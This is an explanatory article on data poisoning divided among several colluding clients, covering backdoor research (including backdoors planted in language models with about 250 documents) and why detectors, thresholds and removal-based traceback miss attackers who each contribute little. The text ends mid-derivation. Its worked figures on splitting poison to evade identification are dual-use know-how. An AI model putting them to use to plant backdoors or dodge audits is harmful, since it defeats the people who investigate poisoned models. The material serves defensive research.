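# Data poisoning by several clients: why attackers are harder to identify when each contributes less

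## Poisoned contributions and how detectors are scored

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Many models now learn from contributions from many separate parties, some of whom may be working together. They can split up an attack that any one of them could have carried out alone, and a detector that examines each party separately then often finds fewer of the attackers.

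A *client*, called a "user" or "data owner" in some papers, is any party that contributes data or model updates to a shared training run. An *attacker* is a client whose contribution contains poison, whether it acts alone or with others.

### What the trainer can see

In the simplest arrangement, one trainer pools everybody's data. The trainer may buy datasets or pay other firms to collect them, and Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) note in *Poison Forensics* that the data often pass through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers. The trainer can open every sample, but it is harder to know who supplied it, especially when the data come from the open web. *SAGE* (2026) cites a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its some 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the collection still pointed to.

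Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside research, and NIST considers them hard to mount. Its examples all involve systems that kept learning from data the public sent in. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Attackers tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to the malware service VirusTotal so that classifiers would mislabel that family.

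In *federated learning* the data stay with the clients. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, set out the usual loop. A server sends the current model, which is a long list of numbers *w*, to some or all of the clients. Client *i* trains it further on its own data, arrives at a slightly different list *w*ᵢ, and returns the difference, *g*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *w*. The server combines these differences, in the simplest version by averaging them over the *n* clients that took part, and moves the model by the result times a step size α:

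*w*(new) = *w* + α · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

The server receives the clients' updates but never the samples they trained on, and it cannot be sure that a client computed its update honestly. An attacker can tamper with the update directly instead of poisoning any data. NIST lists this separately as model poisoning.

Some federated systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic layer that lets the server learn only the combined update. *FedAttr* (2026), which deals with clients who train on watermarked documents and not with poison, illustrates what this costs an investigator: a test on the shared model can show that somebody used the documents, but not who. (*FedAttr* gets the names back by taking differences between paired subsets of clients.)

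*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) hides both the data and the updates. Each client splits every value in its dataset into random-looking shares and sends one share to each of a few servers. For example, a client could split 7 into 52 for one server and −45 for another. The servers train a model by following a protocol for adding and multiplying shares. The trained model is also split into shares, and no server reads the data at any point.

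The protocol guarantees that the servers compute correctly on the inputs they receive, but poisoned data is a valid input. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) showed that an adversary who controlled one client out of twenty could plant a backdoor that worked every time, and could force errors on chosen inputs with better than 83% success, with nothing unusual in the standard accuracy figures. In their defence, each client trains its own model and the models vote. In their tests, this withstood up to nine poisoned clients out of twenty. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) judged that voting schemes and input checks could not stop every form of poisoning, and built a tool to identify the clients responsible afterwards.

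Assuming that an adversary controls only one client is a convenient simplification. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) argue in *SoK* that a realistic adversary controls several, which may be compromised devices, fake identities or a few colluding organisations.

### What the poison does

In a *backdoor* attack, the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch on an image. In a *targeted* attack, it gets a few specific inputs wrong without needing a trigger. An *indiscriminate* attack (also called "untargeted" or "availability") lowers the model's accuracy on everything. Jia and colleagues count backdoors as one kind of targeted attack, while NIST and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treat the two as separate. NIST points out that ordinary accuracy tests usually expose an indiscriminate attack. Research on identifying attackers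 therefore concentrates on the other two, which barely affect the results of those tests.

Poisoned samples also differ in whether their labels are correct. *Mislabelled* (or "dirty-label") poison gives a sample the wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. With *clean-label* poison, the attacker keeps the correct label and makes small changes to the sample itself. Clean-label poison is stealthier because checking samples against their labels reveals no mismatch, but clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples to work.

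### Screening and traceback

*Screening* means looking for poison before or during training. With pooled data, the trainer can drop samples that look unlike the rest. In federated learning, the server can discount or exclude strange updates before it combines them. Nobody has seen the attack happen yet, so the defender has to decide what counts as strange without knowing what the poison is meant to do. Jia and colleagues found that screening did poorly when there were many attackers or when honest clients' data differed widely, since the attackers' updates then no longer stood out. They also point to a structural gap in FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. A client that poisons its data but follows the training procedure exactly produces no such inconsistency.

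*Traceback* begins once the model is in use, when someone notices a harmful output and an investigator works backwards to the contributions that caused it. Shan and colleagues introduced the problem in 2021, for pooled data. Unlike the screener, the investigator has the input on which the model went wrong, and can score each sample or client by its influence on that error. Models also make errors without being poisoned, so a traceback service has to recognise those too. Because the scores concern a single error, if two unrelated groups have poisoned the same model, an investigation that starts from the first group's attack should identify only that group.

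Traceback depends on what the trainer kept. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), federated methods typically assume that someone stored the gradients during training. A gradient is the direction in which a contribution pushes the model's numbers. Developers of code-completion models do not keep gradients, so these methods do not work for those models. Under MPC, a client under investigation could hand over a cleaned-up dataset in place of the original. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the system generate a cryptographic receipt during training, which an auditor can later use to check that the data are the same.

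It also matters whether the investigator is trying to find the poisoned samples or the clients who sent them. Shan and colleagues' method looks for samples. In their 2021 experiments, it found over 96.8% of the poisoned samples, and over 98.4% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. Jia and colleagues later reported weaker results when they applied the method to federated learning, and also on pooled data when the training set was unbalanced. But even a high detection rate for samples is a poor measure of how well a detector identifies clients. Suppose four attackers contribute 97, 1, 1 and 1 poisoned samples, and records show who sent each one. A detector that finds only the 97 has found 97% of the poisoned samples but one of the four attackers. If it instead found one sample from each attacker, it would find only 4% of the poisoned samples, but the investigator could identify all four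 attackers.

Rose and colleagues prefer to score clients directly, at least in private training, partly because publishing a score for every sample could reveal whether a particular person's record was in the data.

### Scoring a detector on ten clients

Take ten clients, four of them attackers. After a harmful output, a detector gives each client a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the investigator sorts them:

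| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | attacker | honest | honest | attacker | honest | attacker | honest | honest | attacker | honest |
| Score | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The bottom two rows need careful reading because the investigator has the scores but not the labels "attacker" and "honest". To accuse clients, the investigator must pick a *threshold* and flag every client who scores above it. *Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the fraction of attackers that the detector flags. *Precision* is the fraction of flagged clients who are attackers. The *false positive rate* is the fraction of honest clients that the detector flags.

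| Threshold | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 100% | 44% | 83% |

At 0.80 the detector has the top suspect right and accuses nobody wrongly, and three of the four attackers go free.

Other metrics depend on the ranking but not on the threshold. The *reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-placed attacker. Here an attacker comes first, so it is 1; if the highest-placed attacker were second, it would be 1/2. The rest of the list doesn't affect it. *Average precision* takes every attacker's rank into account. It is the average of the precision calculated down to each attacker in the list: 1/1 at rank 1, 2/4 at rank 4, 3/6 at rank 6, and 4/9 at rank 9, which gives about 0.61. Researchers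 average each metric over many harmful outputs or repeated runs to get the *mean reciprocal rank* (mRR) and *mean average precision* (mAP). With a single attacker, the two are always equal. With four, an mRR of 1.0 means only that an attacker ranked first each time.

Another common metric is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacker has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest client. In the example, the attacker has the higher score in 14 of the 24 possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.58. Random guessing would give 0.5, so this list scores barely above chance on AUC even though it scores perfectly on another ranking metric.

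A better detector might rank the four attackers first, with scores of 0.58, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51, and score no honest client above 0.40. Reciprocal rank, average precision and AUC would then all be 1. If the threshold were still 0.80, the detector would flag nobody and recall would be zero. A threshold of 0.45 would catch all four attackers with no false positives, but the investigator has only ten unlabelled scores and does not know how many attackers there are, so they cannot know to choose that threshold or to flag the top four.

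Something similar happened when Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on Witches' Brew, a clean-label targeted attack, with one attacker among ten clients. The attacker ranked first in every trial, but at their chosen threshold the tool flagged it in only half of them. The attack was not divided among clients, so the threshold alone caused the misses.

In a more recent case from federated learning, *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust, a rule that weights each client's update by its agreement with an update the server trusts. Attackers' trust scores averaged 0.16 to 0.29, and honest clients' averaged 0.38 to 0.43. But FLTrust excludes a client only when its score is zero or below, and all ten clients stayed above zero in every round, so the rule never identified an attacker. It still protected well against the backdoor, which hardly worked until every client was an attacker.

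### Why thresholds are strict

Lowering the threshold could catch attackers who each contribute less, but it could also flag honest clients. If a backdoor makes a model answer "speed limit", an honest client with unusually many images of speed-limit signs has also pushed the model towards that answer. Jia and colleagues found that such clients can have high influence scores, as attackers do, and needed a second score, computed on a harmless input, to distinguish the two. Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner.

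Small error rates also add up. If a detector flags 5% of honest clients and its errors are independent, the chance that it accuses at least one of six honest clients is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. In a federated system with 10,000 clients and four attackers, a detector with a 1% false positive rate accuses about 100 honest clients. Even if it also catches all four attackers, its precision is below 4%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it still accuses about ten honest clients, and its precision reaches only 29%.

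Rose and colleagues trained models on clean data, scored the clients on ordinary errors, and set their threshold at that stricter level, where only one honest client in a thousand would exceed it. This target rate may not hold once a model contains poison. A rival method scores each client by approximately removing its data from the model. When a single attacker planted a simple patch backdoor, this method flagged 2.5% of the honest clients at the nominal 0.1% threshold.

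A strict threshold protects honest clients but lowers recall, because it also lets through attackers whose scores are only moderately high. Shan and colleagues consider recall most important when several parties have worked together, since stopping an investigation after identifying one of them leaves the others free to contribute again.

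## Dividing one attack among several clients

An attack by four clients can involve very different amounts of poisoned data. Suppose every client holds 5,000 samples and a lone attacker has poisoned half of its own, or 2,500. Three more clients could join the attack in several ways.

They could *split* the existing poison. Each of the four would then hold 625 poisoned samples, or 12.5% of its data, and the total would stay at 2,500. They could *add* poison, each bringing 2,500 new poisoned samples of its own. Or they could *copy* the original attacker's 2,500 samples into their own datasets, so that the trainer receives the same poison four times. With ten clients and 50,000 samples in the pool, the figures are as follows:

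| | Poisoned samples per attacker | Part of that attacker's data | Total poisoned samples | Part of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | 2,500 | 50% | 2,500 | 5% |
| Four, splitting | 625 | 12.5% | 2,500 | 5% |
| Four, adding | 2,500 | 50% | 10,000 | 20% |
| Four, copying | 2,500 | 50% | 10,000 (2,500 distinct) | 20% |

An *attacker's share* is the fraction of the total poison that one attacker contributes. It falls from 100% to 25% however the three newcomers join, but only splitting necessarily makes each attacker's contribution smaller. An attacker who adds or copies sends exactly what the lone attacker sent. That attacker's influence on the model may still fall, because the model can learn the same behaviour from the other three, but whether it does depends on how the model learns and can't be inferred from the smaller share.

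*On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* (2021) presents a defence against up to *k* attackers, assuming that training on any one attacker's data is enough to give the model a backdoor. Each attacker therefore contributes a complete attack, and adding attackers adds poison. A test built on this assumption can show how a defence copes with extra poison, but not what happens when the same attack is divided among several clients.

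When the trainer pools and shuffles all the clients' data, splitting the poison among several clients has no effect on the model. In the example, the pool contains the same 2,500 poisoned and 47,500 clean samples whether one client sent the poison or four did. Only the records of who supplied each sample differ, and training doesn't use them. In federated learning, splitting may change the model, because each client trains on its own data before the server combines the updates.

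### How much poison there is to divide

How little each client can contribute depends on how much poison the attack needs in total. Researchers used to express this total as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, attacks on large models would be very laborious, because large models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage was the right measure.

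The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double their usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, and took a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a clear sign that the backdoor worked.

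The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller.

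Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, though, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them arrived in the same training batch.

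The researchers did not assign the documents to contributors, but for pooled data the division is simple arithmetic. Suppose each contributor supplies 10,000 documents and a reviewer reads 100 of them at random, recognising poison on sight:

| Attackers | Poisoned documents each | Tokens each | Part of each attacker's data | Chance that the reviewer catches a given attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
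| 1 | 250 | 420,000 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 10 | 25 | 42,000 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 50 | 5 | 8,400 | 0.05% | 5% |

If the reviewer reads 100 documents from each of the 50 attackers, the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is again about 92%. The reviewer would very likely discover the attack, but on average would identify only two or three of the attackers.

It is less clear how far the 250-document figure extends. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes, and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though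 in one of their experiments further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The evidence therefore supports a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents for a narrow class of attacks, and other attacks could need many more.

Anthropic also argues that getting chosen text into the training set is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of poisoned examples. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. This counts against splitting an attack, since dividing it among 50 contributors means getting text included 50 times.

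### Many parties, each deviating a little

*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) proves a theorem about what an adversary can achieve against *any* learning procedure, including one with built-in defences.

In their model, *m* parties send training examples to a common learner. The adversary controls *k* of them and can make each depart from its honest behaviour only to a degree *p*, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means no restriction. The limit is on total variation distance, so when a controlled party sends an example, the probability of any event may differ by at most *p* from what it would be if the party were honest. For example, a party that sends honest data 90% of the time and the adversary's choice the other 10% stays within *p* = 0.1.

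Now take any bad property of the finished model, such as misclassifying a particular image, and let µ be the probability that the model has this property when everybody is honest. The theorem guarantees an attack that raises the probability to at least

µ^(1 − *p*·*k*/*m*)

minus an error term that the adversary can make as small as it likes by doing more computation. With full control of half the parties, *p*·*k*/*m* is 1/2, and a failure that had a 1-in-100 chance gets a chance of at least (1/100)^(1/2), or 1 in 10.

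The number of controlled parties and the degree of deviation enter this bound only through their product. Take 20 parties and a 1% chance of failure:

| Parties controlled | Deviation of each (*p*) | *p*·*k*/*m* | Guaranteed chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.2% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.2% |

This follows from the proof, in which Mahloujifar and colleagues pick the *k* parties at random and then let the adversary choose each of their messages with probability *p*. The adversary therefore controls any given message with probability *p*·*k*/*m*, and the bound depends on nothing else about who controls what. The average over all groups of *k* parties reaches the bound, so at least one group must reach it.

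*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, suggests two reasons for limiting the deviation. An adversary might keep its data close to honest data to avoid arousing suspicion, or it might have only partial control over how a party produces its data.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the strength of the best attack, so it doesn't prove that a divided attack is as strong as a concentrated one. An attack at least this strong exists for each row of the table, but the best attack with five fully controlled clients may be much better than the best one with 20 slightly deviating clients. The guarantee is also very weak for backdoors, because an honestly trained model has almost no chance of reacting to an arbitrary trigger in the way an attacker wants. If that chance is one in a million, a product of 0.25 guarantees only about three in 100,000.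 Also, *p* measures how far a client's data depart from honest data, not the score a detector gives that client. The theorem does show that, in general, no learning procedure can make poisoning harmless merely by forcing each client to stay close to honest behaviour.

### Attackers who are not working together

The attackers discussed so far share one goal. When attackers have different goals, their attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to detection.

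Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, gave attackers 60% of a pool of images and divided that part equally among them. Each attacker had its own trigger and poisoned a fifth of its data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the average success rate of the backdoors collapsed as attackers joined:

| Attackers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
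|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 92.5% | 45.4% | 22.3% | 12.7% | 9.3% |

With ten classes, random guessing would produce the attacker's chosen label about 10% of the time, so 100 attackers did no better than chance. Higher poison rates didn't let several attackers succeed at once. When one of five attackers doubled its poison rate, its success rate rose from 10% to 53%, while the other four all ended up below 10%. When all five raised their poison rates to 90%, each ended up with a success rate between 6% and 9%.

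The attackers in the table share a fixed total amount of poison, but each uses its share for a different backdoor, so they aren't dividing one attack among themselves. With 100 attackers, each trigger appears in a hundredth as many images as with one attacker. Some of the collapse therefore comes from this scarcity, and the experiment doesn't separate that from interference between the attacks. Datta and colleagues state that they did not consider attackers who collude.

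A year later, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) did test cooperation in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*. They again gave each attacker its own randomly generated trigger, and varied how many attackers targeted the same wrong label. When 100 attackers were spread evenly over five labels, their average success rate was 20%. When all 100 targeted the same label, it was 99.8%, although each attacker still poisoned only 0.5% of the pool.

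However, the attackers needed similar triggers as well as a common label. The random triggers covered over half the image, so they resembled each other by chance. When the researchers made the triggers as dissimilar as possible, 100 attackers with a common label succeeded only 24% of the time. Datta and Shadbolt conclude that attackers who share a label and have similar triggers come close to being a single attacker, and this is the condition under which a split attack survived in their tests.

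The 100 attackers had together poisoned about half of all the training data, far more than a handful of clients in a large system could manage. A defence could also undo the benefit of cooperation. When the trainer used a training method designed to resist backdoors, the success rate of five attackers with a common label fell from 89–98% to 13–52%. The 2021 results for attackers who share a label are also hard to use, because two tables with apparently the same settings disagree. Four such attackers average about 13% success on CIFAR-10 in one table and about 49% in the other.

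More recent work broadly supports this. *Coward* (2025) planted two backdoors with different target labels in a model, one after the other. The first became steadily less effective as the model learned the second, while ordinary further training weakened the first much less. *Coward* contrasts this with an earlier finding that backdoors can coexist when they share a target label.

Attackers who have agreed on one backdoor behaviour are more dangerous than uncoordinated attackers, who pose a separate problem for investigators. Uncoordinated attackers may be numerous and individually hard to find, but they tend to interfere with each other's attacks, and a failed backdoor leaves no harmful output to trace.

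### Coordinated attackers in federated learning

In federated learning the server never pools the samples, so it takes experiments to find out whether a divided attack still works. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) used loan records and three image datasets to compare a backdoor planted by a single attacker with one whose parts were spread over several attackers. The divided attack used slightly less trigger material in total.

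When attackers took part in every round of training, the divided attack always had a higher success rate than the lone attacker's. It also lasted longer after the attackers stopped. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the divided backdoor still worked 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the lone attacker's. The divided attack also got past two aggregation rules designed to resist unusual updates.

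This is the most direct evidence that dividing an attack in federated learning can preserve or even strengthen it. But Xie and colleagues equalised the trigger material, which does not equalise the attackers' influence on the model. In the MNIST persistence test, four attackers each sent one amplified update while the lone attacker sent one in total, so the extra updates could explain some of the difference between 89% and 21%. These attackers also manipulated their updates directly, so the result may not apply to clients who poison their data and then train honestly.

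CollaPois, a more recent attack, can succeed with few coordinated clients. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on each honest client separately, because an average can hide severe harm to some clients. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the backdoor reached 15% of the honest clients and worked on them more than 70% of the time, even though the server used training methods meant to withstand poisoning.

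CollaPois also needed fewer compromised clients when honest clients' data were more varied, because honest updates then point in many directions and partly cancel out, while the attackers' updates agree. But the attack is closer to copying than to splitting, since every compromised client pushes towards the same result at full strength, however many others join. The results are good evidence that a small coordinated group can succeed, but they give little support to the idea that each member would be hard to detect.

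### The argument, premise by premise

The usual explanation of why divided attacks are harder to trace can now be put as an argument:

1. The attack needs a roughly fixed total of poison, so each of *k* equal attackers can contribute 1/*k* of it.
2. A detector's score for an attacker rises and falls with that attacker's share.
3. Honest clients' scores vary for reasons unrelated to the attack. Neither this noise nor the threshold set to allow for it shrinks when the attackers divide their poison.
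4. Therefore, as *k* grows, more of the attackers score below the threshold, and recall falls.

Souly and colleagues' results support the first premise for simple backdoors in pooled data. The evidence from federated learning is more mixed. The other two premises are about detectors, and none of the results in this section test them.

If all the premises hold, the effect is large. Suppose honest clients' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 then flags one honest client in a thousand. Let a lone attacker score 8 on average, with the same amount of noise, and let *k* attackers who split the poison average 8/*k* each:

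| Attackers | Average attacker score | Recall | Chance of flagging at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 82% | 97% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% | 45% |
| 8 | 1 | 2% | 14% |

Most of the drop comes between two and four attackers, where the average score falls below the threshold. With eight attackers, the investigator will probably flag none of them, although the backdoor is as strong as with one.

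These figures assume that the attackers split one attack, so each attacker's share of the poison and the amount it contributes fall together. If each attacker instead sent a full attack's worth of poison, its share would still fall as more attackers joined, but the amount would not. A detector whose score depends on the amount would still give each attacker about 8 and catch nearly all of them, while one whose score depends on the share would miss them as often as the table shows.

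## Removing one attacker when others remain

To find out whether a client caused a harmful output, an investigator can retrain the model without that client's data and check whether the output changes. But if the other attackers supply enough poison between them, the retrained model still produces the harmful output, and the removed client looks innocent. The investigator could repeat this test on every attacker and clear them all.

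### Scores based on removal

Let *v*(*S*) stand for the outcome when the model trains only on the data of the clients in a group *S*. The outcome could be the probability that the model gives the attackers' chosen answer to a particular input, or simply 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. If *N* is the group of all clients, the *leave-one-out influence* of client *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

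With ten clients, retraining without each client in turn takes ten extra runs. Scoring every sample in a set of 50,000 this way would take 50,000 runs, so most methods only estimate what retraining would show, as Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues explain in *f-INE* (2025).

One such estimate, the *influence function*, replaces retraining with a derivative. Give each sample *n* a weight *w*ₙ that multiplies its loss during training, so that a weight of 1 keeps the sample and a weight of 0 drops it. Let *q* be the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the harmful output. The influence function measures how fast *q* changes as *w*ₙ moves away from 1:

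*I*ₙ = ∂*q*/∂*w*ₙ = −(∇*q*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇ℓₙ

ℓₙ is the model's loss on sample *n*, and its gradient ∇ℓₙ lists how much that loss changes with each of the model's parameters. ∇*q* is the same list for *q*, and the transpose ᵀ makes the product a single number. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how quickly that loss's gradient changes as the parameters change. The formula follows because the samples' weighted gradients sum to zero at the end of training, and must still sum to zero after a small change in one sample's weight.

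To estimate the effect of dropping a sample, the investigator assumes that *q* keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches 0. *I*ₙ is then the estimated difference between keeping the sample and dropping it, and a client's score is the sum of its samples' scores. This first-order approximation is accurate for small changes in weight but may be badly wrong for complete removal.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, measures what a client adds to groups of every size. Imagine that the clients join the training set one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of client *i* is the average change in the outcome at the moment *i* joins:

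φᵢ = sum over all groups *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of clients and |*S*| is the number in the group. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of *S* joined before *i*. Computing the value exactly requires training on every possible group, which takes 1,024 runs for ten clients and over a million for twenty.

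### An attack with poison to spare

Suppose an attack needs 250 poisoned documents and the training set contains 300. If five attackers contribute 60 each, removing any one of them leaves 240 and the attack fails, so each attacker has a leave-one-out influence of 1. If six attackers contribute the same total, 50 each, removing any one leaves 250 and the attack still works, so each attacker's influence is 0. Every honest client's influence is also 0, so the investigator can't rank the attackers above the honest clients by influence.

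*Redundancy* means that the attack still works after any one attacker is removed. It depends on how many poisoned documents the attackers have beyond what the attack needs. With 50 to spare, leave-one-out influence misses any attacker who contributes 50 or fewer. Redundancy takes fewer attackers when they copy the poison instead of splitting it. If two attackers each hold all 300 documents, the attack still works after either one is removed.

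The Shapley value does better in the six-attacker case. When clients join in random order, the attack starts to work once the fifth attacker brings the total to 250. Each of the six is equally likely to be the fifth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/6, while the honest clients have 0.

Real thresholds are not this sharp. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so 250 is not a measured minimum, and the strength of the backdoor varied between training runs. Suppose instead that the chance of success rises gradually, from 2% with 100 documents to 50% with 200, 88% with 250 and 98% with 300. These percentages are invented, but they fit a failure at 100 and a success at 250. The table compares the scores of each attacker when *k* attackers split the 300 documents equally:

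| Attackers | Documents each | Leave-one-out, sharp threshold | Leave-one-out, gradual threshold | Shapley value, sharp threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2 | 150 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 60 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 15 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With a gradual threshold, adding a sixth attacker no longer drops everyone's leave-one-out score to zero at once, but the score still shrinks faster than each attacker's share of the poison. When there are ten attackers, each holds 10% of the poison, but removing one lowers the chance of success by only four percentage points, because the last few documents add little to an attack that already works. The Shapley value avoids this problem by also counting what each attacker adds to small groups, where their documents matter more.

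Even so, each attacker's Shapley value falls as more attackers join. The values of all the clients must add up to the effect of the whole group, so *k* equal attackers get 1/*k* each, whether they split the poison or copy it. Ranking clients by Shapley value would put all ten attackers at the top, but flagging only clients above 0.15 would miss them all.

### When retraining changes nothing

Rose and colleagues proved that redundancy can make retraining completely ineffective, even when the investigator retrains the model perfectly. Their Theorem A.2 concerns two sources of data, one clean and one poisoned. If at least one model achieves the lowest possible average loss on the clean data and also on the poisoned data, then the best models for any mixture of the two are exactly the models that achieve both minimums. This holds whatever the proportions, as long as the mixture contains some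 of each.

To prove this, let α be the clean share of the mixture. A model's loss on the mixture is α times its loss on the clean data plus (1 − α) times its loss on the poisoned data. Neither loss can go below its minimum, so the total is at least α times the clean minimum plus (1 − α) times the poisoned minimum. A model in the overlap reaches that lower bound. Any other model that reaches it must also be in the overlap, because a loss above the minimum on one source would require a loss below the minimum on the other.

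Suppose eight honest clients hold copies of one clean dataset and two attackers hold copies of one poisoned dataset. Poisoned data makes up 20% of the pool. Removing one attacker lowers this to 11%, and removing an honest client raises it to 22%. The best models are the same in all three cases, so retraining gives the investigator no reason to suspect any of the ten clients. Only removing both attackers reduces the poisoned share to zero, where the theorem no longer applies.

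Whether the condition holds depends partly on how flexible the model is, as a small regression shows. Each of the eight honest clients contributes a sample with input 1 and output 0, and each of the two attackers contributes one with input 2 and output 2. The harmful behaviour is a high prediction at input 2. One model can only fit lines through the origin, while the other can fit any straight line:

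| Training data | Prediction at input 2, line through the origin | Prediction at input 2, any straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 8 clean, 2 poisoned | 1.00 | 2 |
| 7 clean, 2 poisoned | 1.07 | 2 |
| 8 clean, 1 poisoned | 0.67 | 2 |
| 8 clean, 0 poisoned | 0 | undetermined |

No line through the origin passes through both the clean and the poisoned samples, so the less flexible model's fit falls between them. Removing an attacker shifts that fit by a third, which exposes the attacker. The more flexible model fits every sample exactly, and one poisoned sample is enough to keep its prediction at 2, so removing one attacker does not change the prediction while another remains.

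Whether the condition holds also depends on the attack. Rose and colleagues point out that backdoors can satisfy it because the trigger need not appear in any clean input, so a sufficiently complex model can learn one rule for inputs with the trigger and another for the rest. But if the attack mislabels ordinary inputs, so that honest clients label an image "stop" and attackers label the same image "speed limit", no model can fit both labels. With the usual training loss, the best model gives each label a probability equal to its share of the samples. Removing one of the two attackers would lower the probability of "speed limit" from 20% to 11%, which the investigator could detect.

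Even when the condition holds, the theorem describes the best possible models, which real training doesn't always produce. Taken literally, it implies that any amount of poison above zero can plant a backdoor in a sufficiently flexible model, but the models Souly and colleagues trained did not learn a backdoor from 100 documents. The theorem is therefore more reliable for attacks in which plenty of poison remains after one attacker is removed. When the attackers have barely enough poison between them, retraining can still expose each one.

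### Relabelling instead of removing

Because retraining is expensive, some traceback tools use *approximate unlearning* instead. Rose and colleagues describe its use in Camel, an earlier tool for private training, and in Shan and colleagues' method for pooled data. The investigator trains the finished model a little further, so that it treats every label as equally likely for the suspect's samples. In effect, this changes the labels on the suspect's data but keeps the data in the training set. If the model then stops making the error under investigation, the suspect was probably responsible.

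Rose and colleagues analysed this shortcut by assuming that the model learns the resulting mixture exactly. Let *p* be the probability that the poisoned model gives the attackers' chosen label to an input with the trigger, and let *C* be the number of possible labels. As before, α is the clean share of the data, and β is the share that the investigator unlearns. If the trigger never appears in clean data, unlearning an attacker changes the probability to

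*p*′ = *p* + [β / (1 − α)] · (1/*C* − *p*)

Unlearning an honest client leaves it at *p*. The poisoned share of all the data is 1 − α, so the investigator unlearns a fraction β / (1 − α) of the poison. If *k* attackers contribute equally and all of their data are poisoned, this fraction is 1/*k*.

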